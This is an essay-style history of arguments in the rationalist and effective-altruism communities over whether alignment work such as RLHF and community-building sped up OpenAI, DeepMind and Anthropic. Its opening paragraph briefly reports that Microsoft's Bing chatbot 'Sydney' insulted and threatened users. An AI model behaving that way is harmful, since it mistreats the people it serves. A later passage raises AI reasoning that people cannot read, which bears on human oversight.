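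Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, provided another comparison in February 2023, when it began insulting and threatening users. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, he argued, the next-best method had produced something no company could sell. This is decent evidence that RLHF mattered commercially, provided Gwern was right. Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when analysts reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. That growth shows that ChatGPT was important, but not how much of its success came from RLHF rather than the free chat window.

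Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who would otherwise have done the work on RLHF. Christiano named John Schulman. He believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he thought Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept this as an independent case, because Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have held back if people like Christiano had argued against the work. He wanted to see RLHF teams at companies that Christiano and his colleagues hadn't influenced.

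### Ngo's history of alignment research

Ngo took up that objection in August 2026 and applied it to all three labs. He argues that a style of reasoning he calls "pragmatic alignment" gave researchers a safety reason for almost anything that made AI more powerful. They justified projects by their expected effects on the world, and their colleagues almost never criticized bad versions of the argument.

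At OpenAI, Christiano and others had proposed ways for people to supervise machines smarter than themselves, but Ngo finds that the engineering that followed was mostly RLHF and differed little from what a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done. Amodei argued that safety research needed a language model capable of discussing human values, and later used 10,000 specialised chips to train GPT-3. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company.

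In 2021, Schulman was working on WebGPT, a model that could search the web. Ngo, who joined that year, remembers him presenting it as an alignment project on the grounds that a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers motivated by alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

DeepMind had bet on agents that learn in simulated worlds and paid little attention to the first GPT models. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, this changed when the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and warned his new colleagues that they were falling behind. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected the method to fail and later said that "you needed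 RLHF to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment, but Ngo points out that building one meant creating Claude's predecessor.

If Ngo is right, the argument that someone else would have done it is much weaker. People who said they were worried about AGI had worked on all three of the ChatGPT-like systems of 2022, and each group could point to the others as rivals who would go ahead anyway. This is the best reply to Christiano's point about replacement, and it means the community's joint effect was larger than the sum of the effects its members would each admit to. It doesn't answer the hardware argument, which holds as long as somebody outside the community would have tried a few years later.

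Ngo is less convincing on how much RLHF itself contributed. He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the small model on ratings from the same kind of people who then judged it. Ngo at first thought this made little difference, but later conceded that correcting for it might bring the factor of 100 "a long way down".

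He also attacks the "overhang" argument, which Christiano had used to defend RLHF. An overhang builds up when hardware or money grows faster than people put it to use, so that AI later improves in a sudden jump. The argument is that early progress uses up these unused resources and keeps later progress gradual. Ngo replies that safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which left almost nothing to slow later progress. He adds that many of them now expect AI to improve its own software very fast on existing chips, in which case the early work brought the dangerous period closer.

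One critic replied that everybody had always accepted an earlier start in the hope of gaining more months between the first dangerous systems and the most powerful ones, and that starting with fewer chips would still help with that. The correction is fair, but it leaves open whether the extra months are worth the years lost before them. Another commenter, who had long found the overhang argument extremely convincing, now doubted that a four-year delay would have made later progress much faster.

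Ngo doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world. He says knowing that would take large-scale reasoning he can't do reliably, and that his real complaint is about people who achieve the opposite of their stated goals and don't admit it. He also changed his mind on some points under criticism. He withdrew a charge that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back research on scaling laws, after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months. When someone showed that Yudkowsky had praised an early RLHF paper, Ngo moved a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

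### Was the influence bad?

Some people accept that the community had a large influence and think it did good. The commenter Noosphere89 told Habryka and Pace that their impact had been "positive and massive". Noosphere89 had once put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 80% but now put it at 1 to 10%, because they had come to believe that researchers could make AI safe by ordinary trial and error. If so, training alignment researchers brings large benefits, and losing a few years does much less harm than Habryka feared. Another commenter objected that easy alignment wouldn't by itself show that Lightcone had helped. That is true, since others might then have solved the problem without Lightcone's researchers. Noosphere89 still thought closing the offices was right.

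Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems at tasks people can't easily check, gave Ngo a more detailed defence. He agreed that alignment work had made AI more profitable. He thought this was unavoidable, because many of the faults that put customers off are alignment faults. But he could imagine a much worse present, in which AI systems caused far more havoc or didn't write out their reasoning in words that people can read. He thought the choice to build AI from language models had helped avoid this, and he asked Ngo to weigh such benefits against the speed-up. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably judge what would have happened otherwise, and that most of what had gone well looked to him like luck. That uncertainty weakens Marks's case, but it equally weakens any confident claim that the speed-up did harm.

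The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the influence. In April 2023 he quoted Habryka's message about the three labs in the Marginal Revolution post *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, wrote that he would give it "a different valence", and congratulated the movements on how much they had achieved. He argued that money for AI safety can't be separated from AI progress, because nobody takes a serious interest in safety until there is progress to worry about. The history only partly supports him. Yudkowsky and his donors were worried when there had been very little progress, but the large sums did come later.

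Cowen also called the people who warn of doom "the greatest accelerationists", for a reason Habryka hadn't given. He argued that talk of extinction and foreign threats hands AI to the national security establishment, which he didn't expect to serve the doomsayers' aims. He suggested they might do better to concentrate on copyright and libel.

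## What he did next and how others answered, 2023 to 2026

After closing its offices, Lightcone still had a website and a run-down hotel, and Habryka kept both. On 30 September 2023 he announced that the hotel, now called Lighthaven, was open for bookings. He later said the purchase cost $16.5 million and the renovation about $6 million. The total would have paid for about sixteen years of the old offices. By the end of 2024, he was describing Lightcone simply as the organisation that runs LessWrong and Lighthaven.

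He also kept funding people. In June 2023, less than three months after the offices closed, he launched a grant round, Lightspeed Grants, and a week later he appealed for donations to Lightcone itself. He stayed on at the Long-Term Future Fund. So he was still doing capacity-building, though he had given up housing and feeding anyone with enough standing in EA.

Renting out a venue is not obviously more selective. Two of Lighthaven's big customers were MATS, which trains alignment researchers, and Manifest, a forecasting conference. Habryka said in 2024 that they paid Lightcone hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that turning either away would have noticeably raised the risk of bankruptcy. One reader couldn't see how hosting MATS could be good for the world if EA community-building was bad for it. Lightcone's need for money explains why it took the booking, but not how hosting MATS could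 be good for the world.

Another user asked what Habryka was trying to achieve by then, and whether he mainly wanted to slow AI down. He replied that his main aim was to see that the people who make the important decisions know more, and that intelligent people with good morals have a clearer picture of what is happening. He thought an attitude that put truth-seeking first served this aim better than EA did.

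He did want AI to slow down, though. When someone on the EA Forum proposed breaking up the big technology companies, he objected that splitting DeepMind from Google would soon create another competitor. He also thought companies that had just lost billions to regulators would be less willing to meet to discuss slowing down, in case the meeting brought further action against them.

### Wishing EA would disband

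In 2024 Lightcone's conference LessOnline fell on the same dates as EA Global, the movement's conference, in London. After the London event, JWS wrote in *JWS's shortform* (2023), a running thread on the EA Forum, that attendees seemed to have lost trust in the Bay Area's version of EA. The clash added to JWS's impression that the Bay Area wasn't very interested in what everyone else had to say. Habryka answered that the clash was 90% coincidence, because the MATS and Manifest bookings had more or less fixed the date. He added that he would have hesitated more if he had still wanted to invest in EA.

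After somebody found this discouraging, Habryka went much further. He wrote that "most EA community building is net-negative for the world", that he wished the community would "disband and disappear", and that he expected it to do enormous harm. He added that substantial reform would be better, but he guessed it was too late, which made him deeply sad. He said he was still around partly to hold people accountable and partly because he had contributed to the harm himself.

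Another user pointedly asked how confident he was. Habryka had just said that very few people travel to EA Global, and someone had replied with registration figures showing that 55% of those in London came from outside Britain. He answered that he was "extremely unconfident", had gone back and forth on it for years, and could easily imagine someone changing his mind within a short time. He guessed that EA is mostly irrelevant to the things he cares about in about 50% of worlds, bad in 30% and good in 20%. A "world" here is one of the ways things might be, given what he knows.

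Those odds don't settle whether EA is bad on average, because that also depends on how much harm or good it does. Call the average benefit in the good worlds *g* and the average harm in the bad worlds *h*. The expected value is then

0.5 × 0 + 0.2*g* − 0.3*h*

which is negative whenever *h* is more than two-thirds of *g*. If harm and benefit are the same size, the result is −0.1*g*. If the harm is twice the benefit, it is −0.4*g*. Habryka thought it likely that EA does more harm in the median bad world than it does good in the median good one, so on his numbers the sum comes out negative with a little room to spare.

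Moving only five percentage points from "bad" to "good" would make the two equally likely, and the answer would then depend on whether *h* is bigger than *g*. Habryka also compared medians, while expected value uses averages. If EA prevents human extinction in a small share of the good worlds, the average benefit could be far above the median, and the answer could turn positive. A few worlds in which EA helps to cause extinction would make it more negative. For people who think mainly about extinction, most of the value lies in these rare cases, which the medians barely reflect. Habryka called the exact meaning of his figures "quite messy".

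By the same figures, there was a 70% chance that EA was harmless or good for the things he cares about. So he wished it would disband because of how bad the harm might be, even though he thought harm was the less likely outcome.

The user had suggested that EA might hasten AGI by continuing to help the labs, and that it might make a government slowdown less likely. Habryka said he worried about both, but he put more weight on a broader fear that EA had a deceptive relationship to the world and worked as a honeypot, where many of the smartest and most moral people get stuck and lend their credibility to bad actors. He named Bankman-Fried and Altman as the obvious examples, and was betting that people would come to see Anthropic the same way. In 2023 he had stressed that the community helped to found the labs and brought AGI closer. Now he was at least as worried that it made the labs look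 trustworthy, which it could keep doing even if it no longer affected the speed of AI.

In another exchange he wrote that he had taken reasonable steps aimed at getting the EA community to shut down or disappear, and would probably take more. When someone asked whether he also meant the people working on global poverty and animal welfare, he replied that EA's parts mostly shared their leaders. He thought the other parts mattered little because effects on technology and the long-term future outweigh everything else. He was annoyed that people who criticise EA over AI are so often told they can't possibly be against bed nets. His questioner doubted that the leaders were shared, because the charity that housed many EA organisations had begun to spin them off, though they still largely shared their funding.

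One critic told him to resign from the Long-Term Future Fund, and asked how long Lightcone would keep an employee who wanted it to close and made decisions with that in mind. The critic also asked why Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, should shut down because of what Bankman-Fried or OpenAI had done. The second question is hard to answer. If EA's work on poverty and animals has little effect on the things Habryka cares about, closing it would gain him almost nothing, and he has at most a case against the parts of EA that deal with AI.

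Habryka said he had considered resigning, but he thought that when people who see a problem leave their posts, only those who don't see it remain. He also believed the fund was probably still doing good, though he was "definitely not confident".

### Leaving the EA Forum

On 2 March 2025 Habryka left the EA Forum anyway, posting a farewell in the *Quick takes* thread he had started in 2023. His best guess was that there was "little point and at least a bit of harm" in continuing to comment there. He was sad to leave behind so much that he had helped build, and sadder to see his own actions "indirectly contribute to much harm".

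His main reason was that a community once open to "any internet weirdo" now took its direction from a closed set of leaders with little record of intellectual work. He no longer saw how an argument made on the forum could change what EA did about AI safety research or AI policy. He didn't mention the three labs. He admitted that some of this was old. At the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2015, he wrote, he and his colleagues had routinely worked to keep control over what EA meant, and had often tried to reduce the influence of the internet weirdos. His farewell was as hedged as most of his writing on the subject: "It sure seems like we all made a difference, just unclear what sign."

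Sarah Cheng, who was taking over the forum, disagreed that arguments there had no effect. She knew of at least two people with real power outside EA who had acted on something they read on the forum, and she thought people in EA often felt unable to ignore criticism. Rohin Shah, who had argued with Habryka about DeepMind in 2023, replied that this sounded bad, because people were responding to how popular a criticism was rather than how good it was. Ben West, another longtime user, wrote that if humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI, there's a decent chance Habryka's work will be part of the reason.

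Habryka's earlier profile on the forum introduced him as the project lead of the rebuilt LessWrong, who often helped with technical problems. After leaving, he added "Deactivated" to his username and rewrote the profile to say that his best guess was that "EA at large is causing large harm for the world" and that nobody was in a position to fix it. He still thought many of EA's principles were important, but he no longer posted or commented there and recommended the same to others. On its own, the new profile makes him sound surer than he was in 2024, when he put the chance of harm at 30%.

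He returned to the forum at least once. On 10 December, Jo_ (2025) posted *The world's largest insect farming company has officially gone bankrupt*, and Habryka commented that the news seemed very sad, since he expected insect farming to involve much less suffering. Cheng also expected him to keep working with the forum's staff behind the scenes.

### The 2026 exchange on capacity-building

In 2026 Habryka returned to the question of the labs in the comments on a LessWrong post about capacity-building. A commenter had argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of capacity-building around existential risk. The commenter wrote that if you count the labs, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far, but that it wasn't clear you should count them.

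Habryka found this "pretty plausible" but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames capacity-building for indirect harms like the labs must also credit it with equally indirect benefits. The community now has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and trying to solve the problem. It is also one of the few places people turn to when they want to work out what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

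The post's author agreed, for similar reasons, but was more optimistic. They guessed that a world without the movement would be worse off overall. In that world, AI would have arrived somewhat later, but not late enough for society to do much with the extra time, and people would have faced the risks with less understanding of them. The author also argued that so much money and interest now flows into AI for other reasons that new capacity-building can hardly speed it up. In their view, the talent most programmes gained for work on catastrophic risks would look "extremely favorable" compared with any acceleration.

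The author is probably right about future speed, since a few hundred more safety researchers won't change the date of AGI much when companies are spending so heavily. But speed was no longer Habryka's main objection. He replied that the biggest problem with most capacity-building is that it undermines what other capacity-building has achieved, though he didn't explain how. Presumably a community that people trust because it warned them early, with nothing to gain, becomes less trusted as more of its members take jobs and shares at the companies it warned about.

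He thought that some capacity-building was predictably very good and some predictably very bad. When someone asked how to tell them apart, he said he had no one-sentence test but offered a rough rule. By his rule, work is bad if it mostly moves people to places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves. It is good if it puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on, with some check on whether their beliefs are accurate. He was fairly confident in the rule for whole classes of work, but expected plenty of individual people and organisations to be exceptions.

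LessWrong does well by this rule. The old offices do badly if a huge part of what they did was to cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, as he or Pace wrote in 2023. How MATS does depends on where its trainees go next. The rule's obvious weakness is that it sorts people by their employer's incentives and not by what they do. A safety researcher who finds and publishes a dangerous flaw in their employer's model would fail it.

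In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter blamed deference. The commenter had spent years recruiting people for a secret research programme without knowing basic facts about it or whether the research was any good, because they trusted a colleague who trusted Yudkowsky. They described many earnest young people raising money and finding recruits for an effort that others directed. The commenter thought this effort had definitely caused OpenAI and Anthropic to exist, and perhaps DeepMind, and that it was unclear whether this was good or bad. This account fits Habryka's worry about growing the community indiscriminately better than an explanation based on incentives does, because people who don't know what their work is for can't notice when it starts to do harm.

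### A new way to give money away

Habryka's most ambitious plan of 2026 was to build a funding platform for donors. He described it in a recorded conversation with Austin Chen, who was starting an incubator for software projects in EA and AI safety. Habryka based the platform on the S-Process, a method he had helped develop for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Jaan Tallinn gives money.

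In the process, a group of recommenders each list the order in which they would fund the applicants, starting with who should get their first $10,000. Donors then choose which recommenders to follow. Software simulates the result, so a donor can see which grants another million dollars would pay for before deciding whether to give one million, three million or nothing. Habryka thought this would suit rich people who don't want to hand their fortune to a foundation run by strangers. He hoped to distribute about $10 million in a first round in August and then run another every quarter.

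He said SFF's decision to stop making quick grants to advocacy organisations pushed him into it. About 25 groups had been relying on that money, and he estimated the delayed grants at $3 million to $10 million. He was still wary of growth for its own sake. He told Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they wanted to help others succeed in a field where they had never done anything valuable themselves. He was tentatively excited about Chen's incubator.

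Habryka also complained that nobody at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still published their thinking as Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith had. Carlsmith had left for Anthropic the previous autumn.

### Carlsmith, a farewell and Williams

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced on 3 November that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that describes that character. He had written about AI systems that seek power and had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it would be. The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust its staff could follow it and either agree or show where it went wrong, which is very close to what Habryka wants from the field.

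Carlsmith is a hard case for Habryka's rule. He moved from a job explaining AI risk to one inside a company that builds powerful AI, which is the wrong direction under the rule. But somebody will decide what Claude is like, and few people have thought longer about how such a system could go wrong. The argument for his move is much the same one Open Philanthropy made for its OpenAI grant in 2017, that a careful person has more influence on the inside. It's stronger here because Carlsmith's job is to shape the product, whereas Karnofsky got one seat on a board. But the move makes Carlsmith less independent. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, although he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

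Other people were leaving the community. One wrote in a farewell on the EA Forum that they had quit nearly every rationalist and EA group chat and ended many friendships. They had gone to LessOnline and Manifest as a last try, and said that most people there, when pressed even a little, admitted to wanting money and power. They also described a date with a woman who hoped to work at Anthropic. She thought AI was dangerous and would make inequality worse, and she wanted to secure her share of the future before it was too late.

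This is one unhappy person's impression. A commenter objected that most effective altruists don't work on AI, and that nearly all of those in direct work earn low salaries. But the woman fits Habryka's October 2022 claim that learning about the danger of AGI often makes people more eager to join in. The writer had also met these people at the kind of event that Lightcone turned to after it closed the offices.

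Connor Williams (2026) took the complaint to a wider audience on 19 November in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He argued that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. Habryka agrees with the second charge, having argued on the EA Forum that people alive today have obligations to the next generations and no right to trade away their influence to AI systems.

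The first charge is more awkward for him. Tallinn, who has long been one of Lightcone's main backers, led Anthropic's first funding round. When Habryka told Chen who might use his new platform, one of his two examples was someone at the labs who has a lot of equity.
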